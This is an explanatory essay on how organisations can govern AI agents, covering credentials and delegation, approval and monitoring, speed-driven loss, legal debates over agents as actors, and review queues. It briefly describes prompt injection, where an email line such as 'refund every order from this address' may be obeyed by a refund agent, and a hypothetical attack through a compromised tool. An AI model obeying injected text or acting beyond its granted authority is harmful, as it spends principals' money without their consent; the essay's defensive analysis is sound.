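# AI Agents as Actors: Can Organisations Govern Systems That Act Faster Than People?

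## What AI agents are and what it takes to oversee them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a software loop. The model plans a step, and the software carries it out through a tool such as a database or a payment system. The result returns to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Deployment picked up in late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a standard way for its models to call other software. By 2026, companies were using agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code.

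AI agents have access to live accounts, so a mistake can result in a wrong payment or a deleted file, whereas a chatbot's mistake is text that a person may still ignore. Two arguments about governance start from that difference. The first, the actor claim, is that an organisation should govern an agent as something that acts, with its own identity, limits and record, rather than as a passive tool. The second is that organisations adopt agents faster than they can oversee them.

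### From chatbot to agent

Suppose an online kitchenware retailer receives about 1,200 refund requests a day, worth $50 on average. A fixed script could handle some of them by paying whenever the order is under 30 days old and the item has been returned. The script does the same thing every time and fails on any case its programmer did not foresee. A chatbot could explain the returns policy, but an employee would still have to make the payment.

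An agent reads a message about a cracked kettle, opens the attached photograph, looks up the order, compares the case with the written policy and sends an instruction to the payment system. If the payment fails because the customer's card has expired, the agent receives the failure as a new observation and may offer store credit instead, even though nobody wrote a rule for expired cards.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call a system an agent only if it runs this loop of planning, acting and observing. They distinguish the model, which does the planning, from the "harness", the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and from the "scaffold", which adds tools and memory. A developer can build a checkpoint into the harness that holds an action until a person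 agrees, so an agent's freedom depends partly on engineering choices outside the model. When Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

Memory lets the refund agent carry notes from one case to the next. Some agents can also start sub-agents, such as one that only examines photographs. Operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the chains of tasks that pass between them, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

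The retailer's agent settles a case in about ten seconds, day and night. An employee needs five minutes to check the same case, and the support team works from nine to six. The agent is allowed to pay up to $200 per order without human approval, which is probably more freedom than most customer-facing agents have. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found firms limiting customer-facing agents to narrow, high-volume tasks under strict guardrails. Their findings describe selected firms in mid-2026 and don't show how common these limits are.

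### Whose login the agent uses

To pay a refund, the agent needs a credential, which is a secret or token that a person or program uses to prove its identity and gain access. Which credential the agent uses determines what the retailer can find out afterwards.

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern. If Dana in support lends the agent her login and it refunds the kettle, the payment log will show that Dana made the refund. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, defines this as impersonation, in which the program is "indistinguishable" from the person within the rights the token covers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white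 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that logs today often fail to separate an agent's requests from the user's own. An investigator then cannot tell which of them acted.

A shared API key is slightly better but still poor. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it. NIST points out that these keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the refund agent and three other programs use one key, the log can't show which of the four made a bad payment, and the retailer can't cancel the key without shutting out all of them.

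The retailer can instead give the agent a machine identity (called a "non-human identity" in much of the literature), which is an account or other identifier by which a computer system recognises software. The refund agent then appears in the log under its own name. If the agent works for a particular person, the log can include both names through delegation, in which a person or agent passes authority to another agent. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation because a program acting under delegation keeps its own identity, and one token can carry both names. The entry for the kettle becomes "refund agent, acting for Dana".

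An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, in this case Dana or the retailer behind her. Security engineers use "principal" more broadly, for any entity that a system can authenticate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use this broader sense when they say they want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal".

Delegation can also set limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a token that names the principal, the task, the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. The refund agent's token might cover one order, up to $200, for ten minutes. If the agent hands the photograph to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive less authority than that, and no power to pay. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make this narrowing at every hand-over the defining constraint on delegated authority.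 According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptographically signed credentials can enforce part of this constraint by preventing later hand-overs from widening the original grant, although in some designs a model helps to choose how wide that grant is.

Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential verifies what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a procurement agent has broad access to a firm's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's name. The firm can trace a payment to the agent, but it still has to work out whether the payment was proper.

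### The parts of organisational capacity

Organisational capacity is an organisation's ability to know which agents it runs, authorise them, check their work, notice when they fail, stop them, repair the damage and answer for it. A firm can do well on some of these and have nothing in place for others.

| Part | What the organisation can do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Know which agents it runs | A list with the refund agent, its owner and its accounts |
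| Authorisation | Decide what each agent may do, and enforce it | Refunds up to $200 per order, no access to payroll |
| Checking | Establish whether the work is right | Staff re-examine a sample of refunds |
| Detection | Notice a failure | An alert when hourly payouts jump |
| Stopping | Halt the agent and withdraw its access | Someone on call can disable its account |
| Repair | Undo the damage or make it good | Reclaim payments, correct the books, write to customers |
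| Answerability | Name who answers for the outcome | The head of returns |

Most of these are familiar from managing staff and software, and agents make several of them harder. Authorisation normally follows least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply that rule when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will require. The retailer faces this problem the first time a refund is due to an expired card. The agent can't complete the refund unless it already has access to the store-credit system, which most refunds don't need.

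The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say detection is difficult because agents generate long, repetitive logs in which useful information is hard to find, and because some of the tools they call may operate outside the monitored system. The agencies recommend that firms regularly compare their register of agents with the agents actually running and refuse access to any that are not registered.

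South argues that when a firm retires an agent or suspects a compromise, it has to remove the agent's identity from every connected system, not just cancel its current credentials. People have to be answerable for what agents do. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, and they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it runs and the guardrails around it.

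The parts also lean on one another. Nobody can disable the account of an agent that nobody knew about.

### Before, during and after the action

Under prior approval, a person must agree before an action goes ahead. Dana sees the proposed refund and clicks "approve". If she checks it properly, she can stop a bad refund before it is paid, but the ten-second agent now has to wait for her. She may also click without looking. NIST warns of this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack in which criminals flood a user with login prompts until the user taps "yes". Software can make the delay less disruptive. South describes a protocol that sends the request to a person's phone while the agent carries on with other work.

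Live monitoring means that a person watches the agent at work and can interrupt it. The agent does not wait for approval, so monitoring works only if the person can follow what is happening and react in time. With review after the fact, nobody has to keep up with the agent. Someone examines the records later and reverses the errors, which works to the extent that the records are complete and the actions reversible. The retailer can reclaim most mistaken refunds with some effort, but it cannot restore a customer record that the agent deleted if nobody had copied it.

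A preset limit, such as the $200 cap, is a restriction that people set in advance and software enforces. Nobody needs to be awake when it takes effect, but it covers only what its designers thought of. Reid and colleagues expect oversight of agents to shift towards such controls, because review procedures designed for human speed become overwhelmed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining approval, live monitoring and later audit. They say designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

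### The response gap and the rollout gap

The complaint that oversight cannot keep up covers two separate problems. The response gap, which ranges from seconds to months, is the difference between how fast an agent acts and how fast its organisation can notice and stop it. The rollout gap, which ranges from months to years, is the difference between how fast an organisation deploys agents and how fast it builds the governance for them.

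Public debate often treats the speed at which agents act and the speed at which their use outpaces governance as one problem, and so do careful writers. Otsuka and colleagues write that agents take irreversible actions at machine speed, then say in the next sentence that the shift is outpacing governance frameworks. But agents act within seconds, while frameworks take years to write. Reid and colleagues come closer to separating the two problems. They describe failures that spread through a system before a person can intervene, and use a separate term, "governance readiness", for whether a firm's governance capabilities can keep pace with the complexity and scale of interacting agents.

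The retailer can have either gap without the other. Suppose it spends a year preparing and launches only the refund agent, with a named owner, a narrow credential, good logs and a rehearsed shutdown. At one in the morning, a faulty update to the returns policy causes the agent to start paying last year's rejected claims, one every ten seconds. Each payment is below the $200 cap. An alert goes out, and the employee on call disables the agent's account after 40 minutes, when it has made about 240 payments. The retailer has no rollout gap, because governance was in place before the agent launched, but it has a response gap of 40 minutes.

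Now suppose that eight departments each start an agent within one quarter, with no inventory, no policy, and no agreement on who owns what. All eight agents only write drafts, and the refund agent's drafts wait in a queue until a clerk checks and releases them. The rollout gap is wide, but no agent can act faster than the firm can stop it. That stops being true if a department connects its agent directly to a live system, and without an inventory the rest of the firm may not find out.

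The gaps make each other worse, but they need different remedies. A slower rollout would not slow down an agent that acts in ten seconds. A cap on total hourly payouts would have reduced the night's losses, but it would not show how many agents the firm runs.

### Three claims and what would count against them

Whether AI agents are actors is partly a matter of definition, since anything that issues payments "acts" in some sense. But evidence can show whether governing agents as actors changes results. The case for doing so would be much weaker if the controls firms already use for ordinary software prevented the same failures equally well. It would be weaker still if treating agents as actors mainly helped managers disown their own decisions.

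AI agents act faster than people can respond, just as a spreadsheet calculates faster than an accountant. That speed matters only if it causes damage that organisations fail to contain. Incident records would count against this concern if they showed that people or preset limits regularly stopped agents before losses grew. So would measurements showing that most of what agents do in practice is slow, easily reversed or already subject to approval.

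The claim that adoption outruns organisational capacity would be doubtful if most firms with agents in live use also had an inventory of them, named owners and a tested way to stop them, or if firms commonly delayed deployment until they had these things. It also matters whether the gap is closing, because a wide but narrowing gap is normal early in the life of almost any technology. Testing the claim requires measuring how fast both adoption and capacity are growing in the same firms, so even a steep rise in deployments is not enough evidence on its own.

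## Should an agent be treated as an actor or as a tool?

People who call an AI agent an actor are usually making one of three arguments, from computer security, management or law. The arguments have different conclusions, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

| Version | Premise about the agent | Premise about governance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | It holds credentials and chooses, while it runs, which permitted actions to take | Firms limit and watch anyone with access and discretion, because an insider can do harm without breaking in | Govern the agent like an insider |
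| Management | It does a job that a person would otherwise do | A job needs a defined role, a responsible manager, separated duties and an end date | Give the agent all four |
| Law | Its conduct can injure people or bind a firm, even if it has no mind | The law already judges those who act for others by outward standards of conduct | Judge the agent's conduct by those standards, without making it a legal person |

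### Insiders and job-holders

Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at Exabeam, makes the security case for treating agents as actors in SC Media's *AI agents are acting like employees. You're governing them like tools*. He writes that firms give agents wide permissions and reuse old service accounts because this is quicker than defining a narrow role, and that no firm would let a new employee start on those terms. He wants every agent that touches production systems to have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, constant monitoring and an accountable owner. Exabeam sells security software, and the column gives no figures on how often current practices cause problems.

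The argument for calling an agent an insider depends on its ability to choose what to do, as well as on its credentials. A nightly backup program may be able to read every file in a firm, but nobody calls it an insider. An article in the lawyers' magazine Solicitors Journal explains that choice matters because an agent's behaviour changes with the documents it retrieves, the notes in its memory and the replies of its tools. Outsiders write some of that material. If an email contains the sentence "refund every order from this address", the backup program copies the sentence, but the refund agent from the kitchenware example may obey it. The retailer therefore has to plan for anything the agent's access allows, not only for what it was built to do, as firms already do for staff with sensitive access.

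The management version starts from the job. In a well-run finance department, one person requests a payment, another approves it and a controlled system pays. The Solicitors Journal article warns that a single agent can acquire the practical power to do all three, and that a quarterly review may find each permission properly authorised but miss their combined effect. Suppose the refund agent is allowed to edit order records, assess claims and send payments. Each permission is sensible, but together they let the agent mark an item as returned and then refund it. A manager who thought of this as a job would split it. She would also ask when the job ends, since an agent the retailer set up for Christmas returns may still have a working account in March.

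### How far the employee analogy holds

Both versions rely on a comparison between agents and staff. Reid and colleagues think much of the comparison holds. They say organisations can extend minimum permissions, separated duties, audit trails and supplier checks to agents without reinventing them. They also list differences between agents and staff, several of which undermine controls that managers take for granted.

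Copies of an agent share their flaws. If one of the retailer's twenty clerks misreads the rule on cracked kettles, her refunds will look different from everyone else's, and a supervisor can spot them. Twenty copies of the refund agent running from one specification will misread the rule in the same way, so comparing their work won't reveal the mistake. Separating duties between agents can fail for the same reason. If a second agent approves the first one's refunds but uses the same model and policy document, it may well repeat the mistake it is there to catch. The retailer gets a real second check only from something that fails differently, such as a person, a fixed rule or perhaps another company's model.

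Agents also lack the stable identity that a personnel file depends on. A running copy may exist for one refund and then disappear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, defines "AI agent" to include any agent that another agent creates, even a copy of itself, and any group of agents acting together. Under that definition, the refund agent, its photograph-reading sub-agent and the pair of them are three agents, and it is unclear which of them has a track record. Managers rely on probation and references because people change slowly, but the retailer can change an agent's prompt, memory or underlying model while the account name stays the same, so six good months may be weak evidence of how it will perform next week.

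Most employees leave the till alone when nobody is watching, partly from conscience and partly because they want to keep their jobs. As Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and liability do not deter an agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that financial rewards would change how an agent pursues a goal, and finds it unclear how anyone could fine an agent or subject it to social disapproval. Written rules are weaker too. The Solicitors Journal article points out that a language model interprets the policy in its prompt rather than executing it as a fixed rule, so a prohibition there does not make the act impossible.

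The analogy with staff therefore holds for the parts of staff management that restrict access and keep records, but not for those that depend on conscience, reputation or fear. An agent may need tighter limits than the employee it replaces. The retailer might let an experienced clerk pay out $500 without approval because she would question the tenth identical claim, but it has no such reason to give the agent the same limit.

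### Conduct without a mind

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. Suppose another shop asks the refund agent about a customer, and the agent falsely replies that the customer has a fraud conviction. No employee saw the message, and on the usual view the agent intends nothing. If a rule requires a guilty state of mind, the retailer might escape liability because it used software.

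Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging AI programs by objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. Courts already apply such standards to people in negligence and contract cases. Where a rule requires intention, Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They argue that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit does not silence a speaker, and that a program has no such freedom to protect.

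Ayres and Balkin call programs agents in their title, but they insist that the programs are not the responsible actors. Responsibility falls on people and companies, who may be liable for what an agent does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks. The underlying principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. When a model's output defames someone, Ayres and Balkin compare the model's maker to the manufacturer of a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist.

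Responsibility here depends largely on what counts as "foreseeable". Developers could claim that a harm was unforeseeable because the route to it was new or obscure, and with a system as opaque as a language model, it will often be both. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility.

Kolt uses stronger wording, calling AI agents "not mere tools, but actors". He draws on the economics and law of delegation to describe what can go wrong. An agent may have information that its principal lacks, it exercises discretion, it may not serve its principal's interests, and it may hand work to others. But he uses agency law, the body of rules for people who act on another's behalf, only to analyse these problems. He reports an apparent consensus that software cannot legally be an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*,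 an authoritative summary of US law, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", although it adds "at present". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise criticises scholars for applying a "duck test", which counts software as a legal agent if it looks and acts like one.

Treating software as a legal agent could reduce a firm's liability in the cases where the software did something unexpected. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that a principal does not answer for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Suppose the refund agent closes a trader's account, which the retailer never authorised it to do. If the law treats the software as a legal agent, the retailer may be able to argue that it exceeded its authority, a defence that is not available if the law treats the software as the retailer's instrument.

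The most ambitious legal version comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), who propose in *Law-Following AI* a new category, the "legal actor", for any entity to which the law attributes actions and on which it imposes duties. A legal actor need not have rights. Young children have legal rights but few duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity could likewise have duties without rights. They acknowledge that the historical case of duties without rights is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model, and that societies may find it hard to withhold rights from agents for ever. Their proposal is meant for future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, and they described the agents of 2025 as brittle.

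O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. After a stabbing, we blame the person and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, they argue that it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The example is good, but it does not quite prove that the duty should fall on the agent itself. A lawmaker who wanted retracting knives would require knife-makers to produce them, and could do so through ordinary product-safety law. Ayres and Balkin would reach most of the same results by placing the duty on the company.

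A separate duty on the agent matters more where nobody can sue the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially concerned with governments, since immunity rules often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits. Replacing reluctant civil servants with obedient software would remove a safeguard that liability rules do not restore. The case for a new legal category is weaker for a retailer, because customers can sue it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that even agents that obeyed every law could cause harm if billions of them made rapid decisions that were individually harmless but collectively destructive.

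### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is often cited in this debate. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even after travelling, but the same reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused to pay, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

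The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and suffer a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that it made no difference whether a static page or a chatbot supplied the information. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

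Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that Air Canada itself argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The decision shows that this phrase was Rivers's reading of the argument. Air Canada's actual submission was broader and odder, since on its face it would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers.

Rivers held the company accountable while treating the chatbot as part of its website, so he needed no theory of artificial actors. That supports the view that existing law will cope. But Ayres and Balkin's approach would have led to the same result, because the tribunal asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care. The case was also easy, since the chatbot gave information but took no action, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how it worked. Medsker and Virmani note that there was a single victim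 with a clear loss, a simple chain of causes and a tribunal able to hear the claim. A customer who loses money after three companies' agents have handled an order may have none of these advantages.

### Objections to actor language

In her lecture slides *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson accepts the word "agent" but denies that it settles who is responsible. She defines an agent as any vector of change, as in "chemical agent". Responsibility, she argues, is something the members of a society assign to one another to keep that society going, which presupposes that they are peers. She sorts entities by whether they can know and carry out the law, and by whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most people and many corporations meet both conditions. A machine that understood the law perfectly would meet only the first, which would put it in the same category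 as a shell company. She describes a language-model product as "by no means autonomous", because the underlying model derives from human culture, a company designs and trains the guardrails, and the user supplies the rest.

Anyone can copy or restart an agent, so it has little to lose, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to punish it. The problem weakens O'Keefe and colleagues' position less, because they want companies to build agents that comply and do not rely on the agents' fear of punishment. It barely affects the security version of the argument. Bryson defines accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility, and giving each agent a separate account helps people do that.

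Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object to looking for agency inside a machine. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, together with accountability for what happens. They cite a study in which some people treated a chatbot as an agent and others did not. If they are right, no test of the refund agent's model will show whether the agent is an actor, and talk of systems with "increasing agency" makes no sense. They also think companies may find such talk convenient when they want to avoid blame.

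Someone who holds the security version can accept most of this, because that version depends on an agent's behaviour being hard to predict and its access being wide, and both are true whatever people attribute to the agent. Timaite and Castelle also allow that regulators could give some systems a kind of "social licence". Their argument does show, though, that somebody decides to treat an agent as an actor, and that this person can be asked who will answer for the consequences.

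Medsker and Virmani argue most forcefully that treating an agent as an actor can hide who is to blame. Engineers call a system "autonomous" if it runs without a prompt at every step, while moral philosophers use the word for a being that can govern itself by principles it has accepted. They argue that a report that attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour" borrows from the second meaning and appears to explain the failure without naming anyone responsible. After the retailer's refund agent paid about 240 rejected claims in one night, a manager could write that "the agent decided to reopen old cases", but it would be more informative to write that the head of returns let an untested policy update go live.

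But calling an agent a tool can also hide the people responsible for a failure. Medsker and Virmani use the researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Their examples include an outage that Amazon attributed to user error, a phrase that treats the system as a tool. According to the Solicitors Journal article, having a human in the loop who has no practical chance to intervene mostly allocates blame "to the last person shown the screen".

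There is little evidence so far that calling agents actors shifts blame. Timaite and Castelle studied how AI researchers write about agency, and Medsker and Virmani discussed three cases, but neither pair compared firms that call their agents actors with firms that do not. The danger is still plausible, since the airline in Moffatt tried to shift blame in a similar way, though it failed.

A more practical objection is that agents bring no new kind of risk. Cosgrove (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, that the problem is the access agents inherit. This is a strong position. If the refund agent can open payroll files, it is probably because somebody gave a support account access to payroll years ago and never removed it. Dana could have opened the same files. On this view, the retailer should clean up its permissions, which it ought to have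 done anyway, and needs no theory about actors.

The weakness is that an agent may use the same access far more than a person would. Dana may be able to open 40,000 customer records, but she opens perhaps sixty a day and would hesitate before reading them all. The retailer's access rules worked partly because staff are slow and get tired. An agent with Dana's permissions does not have those limits, so permissions that were tolerable for her may be dangerous for it. Cosgrove concedes part of this point by writing, in a one-line summary, that agents "amplify" existing risks.

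Those who see an agent as an actor and those who see it as a tool would both start by limiting what it can access. They disagree about whether a firm also needs separate identities, divided duties and a named owner for each agent. Settling that would require comparing losses at firms with and without these controls.

### An actor for control, a tool for blame

A retailer could, without contradiction, give its refund agent an account, a spending cap and a log, as it would a member of staff, and still hold only people responsible for what the agent does. Similarly, a dog's owner keeps it on a lead because it moves by itself, and the owner is responsible when it bites. O'Keefe and colleagues note that animals may act but cannot break the law, and that the old practice of putting them on trial now seems baffling.

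Several of the lawyers hold roughly this view. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate an AI system's legal status from attribution and governance. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, status concerns whether an entity is a legal person, attribution concerns how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and governance covers liability, regulation and insurance. Ayres and Balkin would agree with the implication that a court can attribute an agent's conduct to the company that deployed it without deciding what the agent is.

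O'Keefe and colleagues argue that giving agents legal duties doesn't excuse developers and users, because people who create and direct a new kind of actor take on an obligation to make it law-abiding. But they also think that if people control an agent and the agent has no duties of its own, the law will hold a human assistant to duties that it doesn't apply to software in the same role.

Bryson could accept the arrangement as long as someone can trace each action to a responsible person, but Timaite and Castelle would probably distrust it. If agency and accountability belong together, a company that advertises its product as an agent but says the product is not accountable should explain who is.

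In a paper excerpted in *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, among them corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this design, she says, because they act without legal status and sometimes with no identifiable human behind them. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real issue is enforcement.

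The retailer therefore needs an officeholder with real powers. Medsker and Virmani say that anyone overseeing an agent needs to know why it proposes an action and what data it used, needs time to consider the proposal, and needs a power to refuse that the software enforces. If the retailer lists the head of returns as the refund agent's owner, but only the IT department can change the agent's permissions and nobody shows her its logs, she will be blamed for an agent she can't control.

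## Why speed strains oversight, and whether oversight can keep up

### What a slow response costs

The damage from a faulty agent depends on how fast it does harm, what each harmful action costs and how long it keeps going. As a first approximation:

loss = harmful actions per minute × cost of each action × minutes to detect, decide and stop

Suppose the kitchenware retailer runs five copies of its refund agent, which together can make 30 payments a minute. One evening the faulty returns policy from the earlier example comes back, and all five start paying rejected claims at full speed, at an average of $40 each. An alert reaches the employee on call after 20 minutes. She spends ten minutes working out whether the payments are wrong and another five disabling the accounts. In those 35 minutes the agents pay out 30 × $40 × 35, or $42,000.

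A better alert that arrived after two minutes would save $21,600. But if the retailer then doubled the number of copies, it would have to halve its response time to keep the loss the same, and people can't keep halving their response times indefinitely.

A preset limit reduces the loss without requiring anyone to react faster. If the payment system is set to pay no more than $2,000 an hour in total, the five copies hit the limit after 100 seconds and stay stopped while the employee takes her usual 35 minutes. The loss is $2,000, or $4,000 if a new hour begins during the incident.

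The retailer's customers request about $60,000 in refunds a day, or $2,500 an hour, so a $2,000 hourly limit would also hold up genuine refunds on an ordinary day, and someone would have to release them. A $5,000 limit would interfere less often but let a faulty agent pay out more. Choosing between them takes judgement, but the head of returns can make that choice before an incident rather than during one.

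The formula assumes a steady rate of harm, equal costs and no recovery, though in practice the retailer could reclaim some of the money. An agent that can delete the customer database poses the opposite problem, because a single action does all the harm and stopping the agent a minute later saves nothing. Only a control that works before the action, such as a block or a required approval, helps in that case.

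### How speed leads to loss of control

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a conceptual paper that predates agents built on language models, describes three ways faster computing can cause people to lose control. In the simplest, the situation changes before whoever is in charge can follow what the system is doing or work out a response. The employee on call had this problem for 35 minutes.

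An organisation can also lose control when each agent works correctly but the system as a whole does not. Suppose a pricing agent lowers the price of a kettle because returns have filled the warehouse. Customers return kettles they bought at the old price and buy them again for less, the refund agent correctly pays each of them, and the warehouse fills further. In a shop run by people, this loop would take weeks and somebody would probably notice. Sandberg points out that delays and costs of action act as friction that keeps such loops manageable, and that faster computing removes some of it.

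The remaining cause is poor timing between parts that need to act together. For example, the retailer might freeze all refunds while a separate messaging agent keeps telling customers their money is on its way.

Late information can also make an intervention harmful. Sandberg compares this to steering a boat with slow reactions, where each correction comes too late and the boat swings from side to side. A manager relying on half-hour-old figures may switch the refund agent off after the fault has cleared, then switch it back on just as another fault begins.

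His historical example is an empire whose provinces can arm themselves before troops arrive from the capital, so it has to give local governors the power to act at once. Engineers have done something similar with machines. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and an airbag's control unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. People settled these responses years earlier, so nobody has to deliberate at the time.

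Even an automatic control can respond too soon. Sandberg notes that a sensible decision has to wait for enough information. An alarm that goes off after three unusual refunds will often be wrong. Waiting for three hundred would make false alarms rare, but at $40 each, those refunds would cost $12,000.

Governments and firms can also slow the systems down. Sandberg mentions proposals for compulsory delays on stock markets, where speed has caused trouble for much longer. If the retailer limited its five copies to a combined six payments a minute, the same 35-minute failure would cost $8,400. The retailer receives fewer than one request a minute on average, so most customers wouldn't notice the limit.

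### Human review as a queue

Spending limits catch big failures, but they can't establish whether an ordinary refund is correct. The retailer may want a person to check each decision before the money goes out, and people can check only so many. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model AI-assisted work as a queue for scarce human attention. In the simplest version of such a model, with capacity and arrivals both in cases per hour, the average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision is:

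mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The retailer gets 1,200 requests a day, or 50 an hour. A clerk needs five minutes for each, so five clerks can check 60 an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of capacity | Mean time to a decision | Cases that take over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 85% |
| 80 | 133% | No stable average | Eventually nearly all |

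Going from 50 to 59 cases an hour adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the delay ten times longer. This happens because cases arrive irregularly. Clerks who are idle for five minutes can't save that time for the next rush, and when they have almost no slack, each rush takes hours to clear. At 80 cases an hour, perhaps in the week after Christmas, the backlog grows by 20 every hour. After nine hours, 180 cases are waiting, which would take three hours to clear even if no more arrived.

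For simplicity, the formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with most checks short and a few long, and that the team works through cases in order, like a single reviewer who averages a minute per case. Treating the team as one reviewer makes little difference. With five separate clerks, the average time at 50 arrivals an hour is nearer nine minutes than six, and at 59 it is still about an hour. The assumption that clerks are always on duty matters much more. If they work only from nine to six, they can check at most 540 of the day's 1,200 requests.

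Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, which allows for any pattern of review times:

mean wait before review = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Load is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much review times vary, calculated as their variance divided by the square of their average. In the exponential case, c² is 1. At 50 arrivals an hour, the three factors are then 5, 1 and one minute, so a case waits five minutes and takes one minute to check, for the total of six minutes in the table. If every check took the same time, c² would be zero and the wait would halve.

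AI tends to raise c². Most of its output needs only a quick check, but occasionally an error gets past the reviewer and needs a long repair later. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, checking takes half an hour and there is a 15% chance of lengthy rework, so the average falls to 51 minutes but the variation is much greater. If a new task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the team using AI. The AI team has the shorter queue only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. The figures are invented, but they show why a firm can't infer from faster average handling that its reviewers are coping.

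Reviewers may also respond to a queue by checking less. Every minute spent on one case delays all the cases behind it, so the longer the queue, the higher the risk has to be before a check is worthwhile. Bartolucci and Vivo work out the best policy for a reviewer who weighs delay against missed errors. In one of their examples, when risky drafts become more common, the threshold for checking rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error, which would have been checked before, is now let through unchecked. The model leaves out tiredness and carelessness, which also affect real reviewers.

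One response is to cap reviewers' hours, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes for institutions that handle many submissions. Overload then appears as a growing backlog that managers have to deal with, whereas without the cap it might appear only as hurried checks that nobody notices. But the cap doesn't limit the backlog by itself.

The more common response is to review only the riskiest cases. If software picks out the riskiest tenth of 80 cases an hour, the clerks receive eight and clear them almost at once. The other 72 go ahead unchecked, and if the agent is wrong in 2% of those, about 1.4 errors an hour pass unseen. At $40 each, those errors cost less than $60 an hour, which the retailer might gladly accept instead of hiring two more clerks. A hospital could not accept the same error rate from an agent that adjusted drug doses.

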